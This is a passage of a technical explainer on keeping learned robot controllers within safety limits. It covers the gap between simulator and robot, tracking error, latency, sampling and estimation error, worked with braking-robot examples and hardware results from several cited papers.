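As and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. They scored each collision with an obstacle by the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash counted as a worse violation than a light touch. The Go1 had to follow walking and turning commands, and each control step counted as one violation if any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. That limit already includes a margin,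 because a joint can cross it without reaching its mechanical stop.

To test SPiDR, As and colleagues trained policies from five random seeds and gave each policy five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. Ordinary domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but exceeded it on both real robots. SPiDR stayed within the budget in simulation and on hardware. In an early version of the paper, they reported that the measured cost of domain randomization was 6.2 times SPiDR's on the car and 26.1 times on the Go1. Since SPiDR's costs were within the budget, domain randomization's costs were at most 6.2 times the budget on the car and 26.1 times on the Go1.

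The safer policies did not perform noticeably worse. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward, because the policies from domain randomization were faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and hardware.

Giving the car a smaller budget in simulation worked less well. As and colleagues tried budgets of 7.5 and 0, and both reduced the cost on the real car, but not to within the original budget. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A smaller budget also restricts the policy equally in all states, even where the simulator is accurate, whereas the disagreement penalty applies mainly where predictions differ.

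The comparison on the Go1 also included RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman that trains against pessimistic estimates of future reward and cost. It followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 percent of trials and the robot fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. This is weak evidence against pessimistic estimates themselves, because RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in a single simulator without domain randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason for the falls. The hardware results also include too few trials to show much about rare failures. If a single policy completes ten trials without a fall, its true fall rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95 percent confidence.

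### Effects that no simulator contains

The simulators in an ensemble cannot disagree about an effect that none of them models. If real brakes weaken as they heat up but every simulated brake has constant strength, repeated braking does not increase v. Adding more simulators of the same kind does not help, as with the unmodeled gear wear in the pole experiment. Methods that adjust the training ranges automatically have the same limit, because they adapt only the parameters that someone chose to randomize, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes in its survey of robot learning. Even As et al. call disagreement "a good heuristic" for the unknown gap.

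The heuristic can still work when the simulator leaves out an effect. In one simulated experiment, As and colleagues trained a race car with a simplified model that omitted the forces between tires and ground, then tested it in a simulator that included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the budget. In another, they kept ground friction fixed while training a running quadruped and lowered it in the tests, and SPiDR again stayed within the budget. This is likely because the penalty discouraged large commands, and the missing forces matter most when commands are large. The gentle braking above would protect against weak brakes for the same reason. It might not protect against brake heating, since many gentle stops can also heat the brakes.

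If the simulated brakes all deliver between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s² and the real ones deliver 1.6, the robot reaches speeds that no simulator would have produced. The theory assumes that real and simulated next states have similar distributions. Unless noise masks the difference, that assumption fails and the theory's guarantee no longer applies.

### Training against the worst case

An older approach, called a robust CMDP, avoids the problem of averaging by requiring the policy to meet its budget in every simulator of a chosen set. In the earlier braking example, having to stop in time in every simulator gave the robot some clearance, but the robot still collided when its brakes were weaker than any in the set.

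The worst simulator depends on the policy, and the simulator in which a policy earns the least reward may not be the one in which it violates the constraint most. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, address this with an algorithm that alternates two steps. The first finds the simulator that gives the current policy its lowest reward and improves the policy while keeping it close to the current one. The second projects the result onto the set of policies that meet the constraint even in the simulator that is worst for safety. Sun and colleagues prove bounds on the worst-case reward and on constraint violations at every iteration of training.

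Their set lets the worst case vary independently between states and commands. For a robot, this could mean weak brakes at one distance from the wall and strong brakes at another, even if each real robot's brakes are the same at every distance. The resulting policy may be more cautious than any single robot requires. As and colleagues also object that worst-case methods often require substantial changes to the training software, while SPiDR changes only the recorded cost.

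Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a safe agent in a controlled environment, where violations do no harm. Earlier work had shown how to transfer such an agent safely if the dynamics relevant to safety stay the same. Zubia and colleagues first make the agent robust to changes in those dynamics, then prove that the transfer is safe under what they call a mild assumption. In their tests, the agent also behaved safely in a new environment with different dynamics.

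### Robust safe gradient flow on a humanoid and a drone

A different kind of guarantee concerns the training process itself. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply something close to the barrier condition to the policy's parameters θ. Let H(θ) be the unused part of the constraint, so that a positive value means the policy satisfies it. At each update, their method, robust safe gradient flow, chooses the direction ξ closest to the one that improves reward fastest, subject to

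∇H · ξ ≥ −αH + (β/2)‖ξ‖²,

with positive constants α and β. The left side is the rate at which H changes along ξ. As in a safety filter, training may use up H quickly while there is plenty of it and more slowly as it runs out. The last term allows for the curvature of H, which matters because training moves in finite steps.

Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no policy over a fixed number of updates violates the constraint by more than a calculable amount. This amount depends on the bias in the estimates of cost and its gradient, and on how many simulated episodes each update uses. They also prove that training comes close to a point satisfying the standard conditions for a constrained optimum. Both results apply to the environment that supplies the training episodes, which here is a simulator, and neither includes a term for the difference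 between the simulator and the robot.

The experiments by Mestres and colleagues also fall outside some of the proof's assumptions. The number of episodes the proof requires grows slightly faster than the number of policy parameters. For a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, a sampling error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 percent per update, the formula gives about 350 million episodes for each update. They acknowledge that they used fewer episodes than the theory requires and have no tight estimate of the bias. They also replaced the direct limit on the probability of a violation with a cumulative cost, because the direct limit tended to stall learning. The cumulative cost gives credit to states further inside the safe set, which encourages the policy to keep some margin.

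Policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone were trained in simulators with randomized friction, disturbances, delays or other parameters. The walking humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground, limit its tilt and keep its center of pressure between its feet. In simulation, it violated these constraints much less often than a humanoid trained by an ordinary algorithm, and the final rewards were similar. For squatting, the ordinary algorithm did about as well when a suitably weighted penalty for violations was added, though the right weight varied between tasks.

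Mestres and colleagues then ran policies on both real robots without further training. The drone avoided obstacles, including two that approached it, and stayed inside its arena. They report violation rates from simulation but describe the hardware runs mainly in qualitative terms. The runs show that policies trained this way can work on real robots, but they do not measure how much safety was lost in the transfer.

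### Testing a policy on data from the robot

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that SPiDR's guarantee covers the training procedure and does not certify individual policies for the real system. Its method, Dejavu, tests each new policy before it runs, using recordings from an older policy that already operates safely on that system.

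The test reweights the recorded costs. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose a recorded action, the costs that follow count double. These weights multiply over a run, and the weighted average estimates the new policy's cost on the real system. Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on this average and approves the policy only if the bound is within the budget. It divides a fixed error probability among all its tests, and when a policy passes, later tests can reuse the share spent on it. The chance of ever approving an unsafe policy therefore stays within a chosen limit, however many updates follow. A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but the test may need more real data.

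Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators. The method works best when the new policy resembles the old one. If every recorded action in a run is 5 percent more likely under the new policy, the run's weight after 100 steps is about 130, and a few runs dominate the estimate. The old policy must also sometimes take the actions that the new one would choose. A robot that always starts braking 35 cm from the wall produces no data about continuing at full speed to 30 cm, so its recordings cannot show whether a policy that brakes later is safe.

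## Tracking error and unmodelled forces

A robot can exceed its limits even when every command it receives is within them. Suppose the braking robot's controller commands 1 m/s, but the robot is rolling down a slight slope and moves at 1.05 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², it needs 27.6 cm to stop instead of 25 cm. If it starts braking 25 cm from the wall, it hits the wall at 0.32 m/s.

### How a command becomes motion

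Most learned policies do not command forces. As Muraccioli and colleagues describe, they usually output a target position for each joint, and a faster low-level controller turns the targets into motor torques. The usual rule is proportional-derivative (PD) control:

torque = K_p · (target − position) − K_d · velocity.

The K_p term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the K_d term damps the motion. The joint settles at the target only if nothing else pulls on it. Suppose K_p is 100 Nm per radian and a load missing from the model pulls on the joint with 5 Nm. The joint then settles 0.05 radians past its target, where the spring torque balances the load. If the target was 0.02 radians inside the joint's limit, the joint ends up 0.03 radians outside it.

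Checking the targets alone would miss this violation. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) argues that a filter acting on joint targets has to account for forces as well as positions, because those targets implicitly set motor torques. Its filter computes a safe torque from a model of the robot's dynamics and contacts, then converts that torque back into joint targets.

Saturation can also make a robot's motion differ from the command. A motor cannot exceed its maximum torque, and a walking robot has similar limits on how fast it can move and turn. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023), a four-legged Unitree A1 avoids obstacles using a walking controller that follows speed and turning commands only up to fixed limits. The safety filter therefore selects safe commands within those limits. Without them, the filter might command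 a sharper turn than the robot could make.

Each layer between the filter and the motors adds room for such differences. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, Paredes and Hereid (2026) filter where a simulated Digit humanoid places its feet. They predict the next step with a simplified pendulum model, and a separate controller moves the legs. In a trial with external disturbances, their method reduced violations compared with an unconstrained policy. But the guarantee covers only the pendulum model, and they note that the full robot may deviate from it because of model mismatch and imperfect low-level tracking.

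### A controller that lags

Even an accurate low-level controller needs time to respond. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at distance d, and a filter limits its commanded speed to λd. If the robot followed this command exactly, it would slow down exponentially and never reach the wall. In practice its speed v lags behind:

dv/dt = −κ(v − λd).

The tracking rate κ describes how quickly the speed approaches the command. With κ = 2 per second, the gap between the speed and a constant command shrinks by 63 percent in half a second.

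If the robot starts 1 m from the wall at 1 m/s, with λ = 1 per second, it is moving at exactly the commanded speed. For κ = 2 per second, its distance to the wall after t seconds is e^(−t) · cos t metres. It reaches the wall after 1.57 seconds and would overshoot by 6.7 cm if the wall were only a line on the floor. For κ = 4 per second, it never reaches the wall. In this model, the robot avoids overshooting only if κ is at least 4λ.

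*Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result. Its filter computes a safe velocity from the positions of the robot and the obstacles, without a model of the robot's forces, and a separate controller tracks that velocity. If the tracking error decays at rate κ, the robot stays safe when κ > λ and the initial error is small enough for the robot's initial distance from the boundary. This condition is weaker than κ ≥ 4λ because it assumes that the error keeps shrinking even while the safe velocity changes. The lagging controller above doesn't meet that assumption, because it reacts to a change only after an error has appeared.

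Molnar and colleagues showed the difference in a simulation where a simple controller with κ = 1 per second steered an object around two obstacles. The object avoided them when λ was 0.1 or 0.2 per second, but not when it was 0.5 or 1. At λ = 0.5, κ is larger than λ but less than 4λ.

In hardware tests, a racing drone and an A1 both completed an obstacle course with λ = 0.2 per second. This setting is cautious because it limits a robot 1 m from an obstacle to approaching at no more than 0.2 m/s. Molnar and colleagues say they did not tune the drone's λ for performance and that a higher value might have worked.

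*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) restates the condition κ > λ for robots with several layers of control running at different rates, and its guarantee also assumes good tracking. A planner can instead allow for tracking error. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) does this for a Segway whose PD controller cannot follow planned paths exactly, by including a bound on the error in the planning model.

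### How far a bounded error can push the robot

Lag is a temporary error, but an unmodeled force can keep pushing the robot toward its limit. Suppose the filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −λh in its model, while on the real robot h can fall faster than predicted by up to δ. The real robot then satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −λh − δ.

Moving λh to the left and multiplying by e^(λt) gives

d/dt (e^(λt) · h) ≥ −δ · e^(λt).

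Integrating from 0 to t and dividing by e^(λt) gives a bound on how far the robot can leak out of its safe set:

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−λt) − (δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

The robot's initial safety margin decays toward zero, while the possible further loss of margin grows toward δ/λ. Muraccioli and colleagues derive this bound for joint velocities. Engineers call this kind of guarantee input-to-state safety (ISSf).

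Suppose a joint is turning 0.4 rad/s below its velocity limit, λ is 5 per second, and unmodeled forces can add up to δ = 0.5 rad/s² of acceleration. The joint can then exceed its limit by at most δ/λ = 0.5/5 = 0.1 rad/s. In the worst case, it crosses the limit after 0.32 seconds and then approaches that bound. This happens only if the policy keeps pushing toward the limit and the error always acts in the same direction at full strength.

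Unmodelled forces push a joint past its position limit by a different amount, because a force changes the joint's acceleration directly and its position only through its velocity. In the position condition that Muraccioli and colleagues use, the excess approaches 4δ/λ² at the least damped setting, which is 0.08 radians with the same numbers.

Raising λ shrinks both leaks. Doubling it to 10 per second halves the velocity leak to 0.05 rad/s and reduces the position leak to 0.02 radians. But a larger λ makes the filter act later and more abruptly. The filter lets a joint accelerate at up to λh, so if the policy commands 10 rad/s², the filter begins to intervene 2 rad/s below the limit when λ is 5, but only 0.2 rad/s below it when λ is 50. With the larger λ, it has to remove most of that acceleration in about 0.02 seconds instead of 0.2.

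Real motors may not respond that quickly, in which case raising λ increases the tracking error and therefore δ. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a higher barrier rate makes a robot more aggressive and a higher control rate makes it more cautious.

Both effects appear in the earlier wall example. With κ = 2 per second, λ can be at most 0.5 per second without causing overshoot. If the robot also moves 5 cm/s faster than commanded, it ends up 5/0.5 = 10 cm past the line. With κ = 20 per second, λ can be 5 per second, and the same speed error puts the robot 1 cm past the line. Improving the low-level controller therefore allows a higher λ, which reduces the leak.

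### Hardware tests on an arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their filter on both the H1 and a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm. The arm ran a publicly available policy trained to reach targets without safety constraints. The policy ran at 100 Hz and the controller at 1,000 Hz. When the arm moved back and forth between two points 20 cm apart, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy, with a tolerance of 0.5 mm. The researchers then started the arm from a position that the policy had not been trained on. The policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered the arm's safety shutdown, but with the filter the arm stayed within its limits.

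The H1 was harder to model. The manufacturer's model file and the real robot differed in mass by more than 8 kg, over 10 percent of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues brought the model closer to the robot by adding known masses and checking how well the joints followed their targets, but it was still not exact. They used this model to train the walking policy and to run the filter.

The force estimate described earlier compensates for part of the remaining error. The disturbance observer that produces it also detects torques caused by inaccurate motors and incorrect mass values. The filter includes the estimate in its equations of motion, so only the forces and torques that the observer misses contribute to δ.

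The policy ran at 40 Hz and the filter at 400 Hz, because higher rates caused delays in the robot's software interface. That interface accepts only joint targets, so the filter computed a safe torque and then solved the PD rule for the target that would produce it.

Muraccioli and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The torque version stays as close as possible to the policy's torques. The acceleration version stays as close as possible to the accelerations those torques would produce, which makes it more sensitive to errors in the mass model. They ran the policy alone and with each version for about a minute, on the robot and in simulation, with a commanded walking speed of zero. The table shows violations per second on the real robot, with simulation results in brackets.

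| Limit | Policy alone | Torque version | Acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 1.32 (0) |
| Self-collision | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Torque | 8.97 (3.14) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Total | 10.04 (3.14) | 0.80 (0) | 1.32 (0) |

Torque limits account for 89 percent of the policy's violations on the real robot. The policy also exceeded these limits in simulation, even though its training had included them, so the mismatch between simulator and robot cannot explain all of the torque violations. Both versions of the filter eliminated these violations. Torque limits are the easiest for a filter to enforce because the filter chooses the torque command itself.

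Joint velocity depends on how the robot responds to that torque. The policy was trained without velocity limits, yet all three controllers stayed within them in simulation. On the real robot, all three exceeded them. The policy alone averaged 1.05 violations per second, compared with 0.80 for the torque version and 1.32 for the acceleration version. Over a minute, that is about 63, 48 and 79 violations, respectively. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, especially if violations cluster when a foot lands. The 92 percent drop in total violations is therefore good evidence that the filter enforces torque limits, but weak evidence that it makes joint velocities safer.

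Other measurements suggest that model error affected the acceleration version more. In simulation, the acceleration version stayed 14 percent closer to the policy's intended accelerations than the torque version did. On the real robot, this advantage fell to 1 percent, and the acceleration version's average change to the policy's torques was almost five times as large.

### When no command satisfies the limits

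The leak bound assumes the robot can always carry out the command the filter requires. The braking robot cannot do this once an error has pushed it outside its safe set. At 1.05 m/s and 25 cm from the wall, h is −2.6 cm. With λ = 10 per second, the barrier condition requires about 2.5 m/s² of braking, but the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s². The filter's optimization problem is then infeasible, meaning no available command satisfies all the constraints.

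Muraccioli and colleagues studied infeasibility and falls only in simulation, because of the risk to the robot. They ran 200 trials per controller, each ending when the H1 fell, violated a safety limit by more than a small tolerance or reached 60 seconds. Infeasibility occurred only on uneven ground, at a rate of about 5 percent for the torque version and 11 percent for the acceleration version. When it occurred, the controller either damped the joints' motion or temporarily returned to the policy's own command, with torques capped at their limits. Neither fallback preserves the formal guarantee, and the choice between them did not significantly affect how long the robot kept walking.

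The filter also didn't prevent falls. In a test on flat ground with a high commanded speed, every trial of the unfiltered policy ended in a joint-limit violation or a collision between body parts, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, every trial ended in a fall, after a median of 2.96 seconds for the acceleration version and 3.10 seconds for the torque version. When the researchers let the unfiltered policy continue despite violations, the robot lasted about as long as it did with the filter. The filter therefore seems to have lengthened trials by avoiding violations that would have ended them, not by improving balance. None of its constraints covered balance, although a fall can also damage a robot or hurt someone nearby.

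### Commanded and measured motion

A safety score can describe either the commands a robot receives or the motion it carries out. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that satisfies its constraints at 100 percent of control steps. The method works with policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of joint targets, which they produce by refining random numbers over several steps. If a refinement would cross a limit, the method shortens it to end at the limit. The same rule applies during training, so the policy learns to work with it.

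The constraints in the main experiments apply to these targets. They limit each target's position and the change from one target to the next, starting from the joint's current position. The method's design guarantees that the commands satisfy these constraints at every step. This is useful because, without ActSafeGuard, one of the two policies tested kept its targets within the position limits at only 51 percent of steps, even though Ma and colleagues had derived those limits from its training data. But targets exactly at a limit leave no margin for tracking error. The joint carrying an unmodeled load would rest outside its limit even though its targets satisfied the constraints at 100 percent of steps.

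The score also depends on how strict the limits are. Ma and colleagues set each velocity limit to the largest change between consecutive steps in the training data. For one joint in a shoe-placing task, the limit is 3.98 radians per step, more than half a turn. Most of the other limits are below 0.2 radians, so a single outlier in the data may have made this one almost meaningless.

Ma and colleagues also tested the method on a real two-armed robot, with five trials on each of two tasks. It succeeded in all ten trials, while the unmodified policy succeeded in nine. The method's plotted actions stayed within the constraints. The results show that the method can work on hardware, but they do not include a measured violation rate for the arm's motion.

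A robot's measured motion can violate a safety constraint even while a safety filter is active. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 humanoid follow a reaching motion that passed too close to a basketball. A barrier-function filter with a buffer of about 4 cm around the ball was active throughout. With a policy trained without the filter, the measured clearance was negative for an average of 47 percent of the recorded time. Operators had to stop five of the ten trials because the robot was thrashing violently.

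The filter contributed to the thrashing by keeping the hand away from the reference motion. The policy responded to the resulting tracking error by reaching forward again. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) proves that a filter's corrections cause only a bounded tracking error, which disappears after the filter stops intervening. But the proof assumes a simple stable tracking controller, and a learned policy may not behave like one.

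Mohnot and colleagues then trained the policy further with the filter active and gave it information about the nearest constraint. The time in violation fell to 8 percent, and no trial had to be stopped. The same method reduced another policy's time in violation from 7.6 to 5.2 percent, but its average position error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 cm.

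## Latency, sampling and errors in the measured state

A safety filter chooses its command from a measurement of the robot's state, which can be out of date or wrong. It also checks its condition only at intervals. Each of these errors makes the braking robot start to brake too late:

- **Latency:** Sensing the wall, computing a command and engaging the brakes takes 100 ms. At 1 m/s, the robot travels 10 cm in that time.
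- **Sampling:** The controller checks the distance 50 times per second. The robot can pass its braking point just after one check and travel up to 2 cm before the next.
- **Estimation error:** The sensor reads 2 cm too much, so the robot brakes 2 cm too late.

In the worst case, these add up to 14 cm, so a robot that plans to brake 25 cm from the wall starts braking at 11 cm and hits it at 0.75 m/s.

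### Why latency always uses up margin

With a delay of τ, the filter works with an old value of h. For a short delay, the error is approximately

h(t − τ) − h(t) ≈ −τ · dh/dt.

This error is positive whenever h is falling, so a robot moving toward the boundary always appears safer than it is. The sign reverses when the robot moves away, but the danger is then decreasing.

Zero-mean sensor noise makes the robot brake too early about as often as too late, but latency makes it brake too late on every approach. Latency therefore reduces the margin in the same way as brakes that are weaker than the model assumes. At 1 m/s, a delay of 100 ms reduces a 12 cm margin to 2 cm.

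Averaging sensor readings reduces noise but adds latency. If a sensor takes 100 readings per second and the controller averages the last ten, the average reading is 45 ms old. Independent errors of 2 cm shrink to about 0.6 cm, but if the robot is driving towards a wall at 1 m/s, averaging makes it appear 4.5 cm further from the wall than it is.

Latency can also make a robot overshoot a limit that its filter would otherwise enforce. Suppose the filter sets the robot's speed toward a wall to λd, where d is the measured distance to the wall and λ = 10 per second, and the robot starts from rest 10 cm away. If the readings are delayed by τ = 100 ms, the filter uses the initial reading of 10 cm for the first 100 ms, so the robot drives at 1 m/s and reaches the wall. During the next 100 ms, the delayed readings fall from 10 cm to zero, and the robot moves 5 cm past the wall. In this model, a robot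 starting from rest stays on the safe side only if λτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, so a 100 ms delay limits λ to about 3.7 per second.

### Predicting the state over the delay

A controller can compensate for a known delay by choosing each command for the state the robot will be in when the command takes effect. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, develop this method for barrier functions. If f describes how the state changes without a command and g describes the effect of a command u, the predicted state is

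x(t + τ) = x(t) + ∫₀^τ [f(x(t + s)) + g(x(t + s)) · u(t + s − τ)] ds.

All the commands in this integral are already on their way to the motors. The controller therefore works as follows:

1. It stores the commands it sent during the last τ seconds.
2. It starts from the latest measured state and simulates the effect of those commands.
3. It chooses a new command that satisfies the barrier condition at the predicted state.

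The predicted state responds to the new command without delay, so the ordinary barrier guarantee applies to it. The real robot reaches the same states τ seconds later.

While the braking robot drives at a constant 1 m/s, its predicted distance is 10 cm shorter than the measured one, so it starts braking at a measured distance of 35 cm. Once the controller has commanded braking, it needs the stored commands, because without them it would plan as though it had never told the robot to brake. If it commanded full braking 50 ms ago, the brakes have not engaged yet. The robot will continue at full speed for another 50 ms and then brake for 50 ms, so its predicted speed is 0.9 m/s and its predicted travel is 9.75 cm.

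A fixed 10 cm buffer would also prevent the collision, but it would stop a slow robot unnecessarily early. At 0.2 m/s, the robot travels only 2 cm during the delay, and the prediction adjusts for speed. But prediction doesn't create a margin, because the robot still plans to stop with its bumper touching the wall.

The filter can't change what happens before its first command takes effect. If an operator switches it on when the robot is 30 cm from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, only 20 cm remains when the brakes engage, which is less than the robot needs to stop. The proof by Molnar and colleagues therefore assumes that the robot stays safe during this initial period.

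Predictions are less reliable when other people or vehicles can move. Molnar and colleagues simulated an automated car following a human-driven one, with a delay of 1 second. Without prediction, the automated car violated its safety constraint even when the car ahead drove at a constant speed. Predicting that the car ahead would keep its current speed prevented this, but the automated car violated the constraint again when the car ahead slowed down.

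They then added a bound on the prediction error. If the leader can accelerate or brake at up to ā, then after a delay τ its speed can differ from the prediction by up to āτ and its position by up to āτ²/2. For ā = 2.5 m/s² and a 1-second delay, these bounds are 2.5 m/s and 1.25 m. With the bounds included, the following car stayed safe and kept slightly more distance than necessary. A 100 ms delay would reduce them to 0.25 m/s and 1.25 cm. The position bound shrinks faster because it depends on the square of the delay.

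The controller also needs the length of the delay. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) simulated a car with a 1.2-second actuation delay approaching a slower car. The car's filter had to keep a safe distance and limit acceleration and braking to 1.96 m/s². Without prediction, the car violated both limits, because a late correction has to be stronger. Similarly, if the braking robot's brakes engage 15 cm from the wall, it must decelerate at 3.3 m/s² to stop in time, which is more than the brakes can deliver.

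In simulations by Kiss and colleagues, the car stayed within both limits when the prediction was accurate, but violated its distance limit when the controller assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds. They restored safety by adding a term that tightens the barrier condition, mainly near the boundary. The term was large enough for this simulated error, but they list tests on real hardware as future work.

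### The time between checks

Between samples, the command stays constant while the state continues to change. A sampled-data barrier condition adds enough slack to cover this interval. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, give an earlier result of this kind. For a sampling period T, the command must satisfy

dh/dt + λh ≥ (l₁/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1)

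at each sample. The constant l₂ is a bound on how much dh/dt can change per unit change in the state while the command stays the same. To get l₁, the designer adds the corresponding bound for λh and multiplies the sum by the fastest rate at which the state can change. For short sampling periods, the right-hand side is approximately l₁T.

For a robot whose speed v the filter sets directly, dh/dt is −v and does not depend on distance. The right-hand side then becomes λ · v_max · T, where v_max is the robot's top speed, and the condition simplifies to

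v ≤ λ(d − v_max · T).

At a top speed of 1 m/s and 50 samples per second, the robot acts as though the wall were 2 cm closer.

This margin is larger than the example requires. The filter slows the robot near the wall, so the robot travels much less than 2 cm between samples there. Even without the added term, the robot covers only a fraction λT of its remaining distance in each period, so it never crosses the line if λT is at most 1. The general condition is more conservative because it assumes the state always changes at its fastest possible rate. Oruganti and colleagues suggest a less conservative version that estimates which states the robot can reach within one period.

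They also combine sampling with estimation error. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε and the state changes at a rate of at most Δ, the true state stays within

ε + TΔ

of the last estimate until the next sample. An outside disturbance adds a further term to Δ. With a 2 cm position error, a 20 ms period and a speed of 1 m/s, the true position is within 4 cm of the last estimate. A simulated wheeled robot using their full condition avoided obstacles without violating its constraints, despite both disturbances and measurement errors.

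### Chattering at the boundary

Sampling causes a different problem when the command has almost no immediate effect on h. For the braking robot,

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u,

where u is its acceleration. At v = 0, u drops out of the equation. The barrier condition then allows any command as long as the robot is inside its safe set, including full acceleration toward the wall.

Suppose the robot stands 1.5 cm from the wall, the filter runs ten times per second and the policy commands 2 m/s² forward. The filter allows this command because the robot isn't moving. After 100 ms, the robot has moved 1 cm and is traveling at 0.2 m/s. It now needs another 1 cm to stop but has only 0.5 cm, so it hits the wall even under full braking. A filter that ran continuously would start to limit the acceleration as soon as the robot moved.

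From slightly further away, the robot stops in time and the policy can push it forward again. The filter then alternates between allowing the policy's command and correcting it sharply, which engineers call chattering. In this example, one push followed by full braking moves the robot a distance of aT², which is 2 cm at 10 samples per second and 0.8 mm at 50. Faster sampling therefore makes each movement smaller but does not remove the cause of the chattering.

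Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a safety filter on a model identified from quadrotor data. The filter ran 1,000 times per second, but the system still left its safe set, as it did without a filter. The system had reached states where the command did not affect dh/dt, the rate of change of the barrier function h, so the filter let the unsafe policy's command through.

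They propose three remedies. The first changes what the filter minimizes. If s is the sensitivity of dh/dt to the command (−v/a for the braking robot), the filter minimizes

‖u − u_policy‖² + (r/s²)‖u − u_backup‖²,

where u_backup comes from a controller known to be safe and r is a weight. As s approaches zero, the filter follows the backup controller instead of the policy. When s is almost exactly zero, it uses the backup command alone. This requires little extra computation, but the backup controller has to move the robot out of the problematic states, or it will stay in control indefinitely.

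Another remedy shifts or rotates the safe set so that s is zero only where the policy is already safe. The designer must then verify the new barrier function. The last remedy replaces a curved safe set with one bounded by flat surfaces, chosen so that the command always affects each constraint. This can exclude some safe states, and adding surfaces to recover them increases computation. Brunke and colleagues tested their remedies in simulation and on a real quadrotor.

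*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) uses several barrier functions together to keep the filter active, and derives an upper limit on the sampling period that ensures safety. The quadrotor simulation shows why such a limit is useful, since whether a period of 1 ms is short enough depends on the robot and its barrier function.

### Allowing for a wrong estimate

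A robot cannot remove estimation error by predicting the future more accurately if its prediction starts from the wrong position. Measurement-robust barrier functions instead require a command that is safe for every state consistent with the measurement. If the estimated state is wrong by at most ε, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −λh + (L₁ + L₂‖u‖)ε,

with h and dh/dt calculated at the estimated state. L₁ is a bound on how quickly λh and the part of dh/dt that does not depend on the command can change with the state. L₂ is the corresponding bound for the effect of the command. The added term is therefore at least as large as any mistake in the condition that the estimation error could cause.

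For a robot with directly controlled speed, L₁ is λ and L₂ is zero. The filter limits the speed to λ(d̂ − ε), where d̂ is the measured distance and ε is the error bound. If ε is 2 cm, the robot stops when the sensor reads 2 cm, and its real clearance is then between 0 and 4 cm.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) reported the first hardware test of this approach in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They used a modified Ninebot E+ Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance as it drives, and its center had to stay within 2 m of the starting point. Because a balancing robot cannot simply brake at that limit, the filter also simulated one second of a backup controller and required the robot to remain safe throughout.

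Cosner and colleagues tested a Segway whose position was estimated using an onboard camera. They used motion-capture data to choose a 0.4 m bound on the error in this estimate. They drove the Segway toward a position limit at its top speed of 1 m/s, with the filter running 250 times per second. With an ordinary barrier filter, the true position crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds, even though the estimated position stayed within it. With the measurement-robust filter, both positions stayed within the limit. The result was the same in a simulation with a constant 0.4 m error, where the ordinary filter failed after 3 seconds.

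The experiment shows that a filter can detect no violation while the robot is violating its constraint. It is weaker evidence for the formal guarantee because it covered only one simple maneuver, and the researchers estimated some of the bounds in the condition by sampling states in simulation, which may underestimate the true maximums. Under the simpler speed-controlled model, protecting against errors of up to 0.4 m would also stop the robot 0.4 m short of the limit when the camera measurement was exact, and up to 0.8 m short when the camera made the robot seem closer to the limit than it was.

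A wrong speed estimate can matter as much as a wrong position. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, without a delay, the following car overestimated the leader's position by 1 m and its speed by 1 m/s, and violated its constraint. The car stayed safe when the filter allowed for errors of up to 1.4 m and 1.4 m/s. In this example, the terms added to the filter had the same effect as assuming that the leader was as close and as slow as those bounds allowed.

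### Robustness without a known error bound

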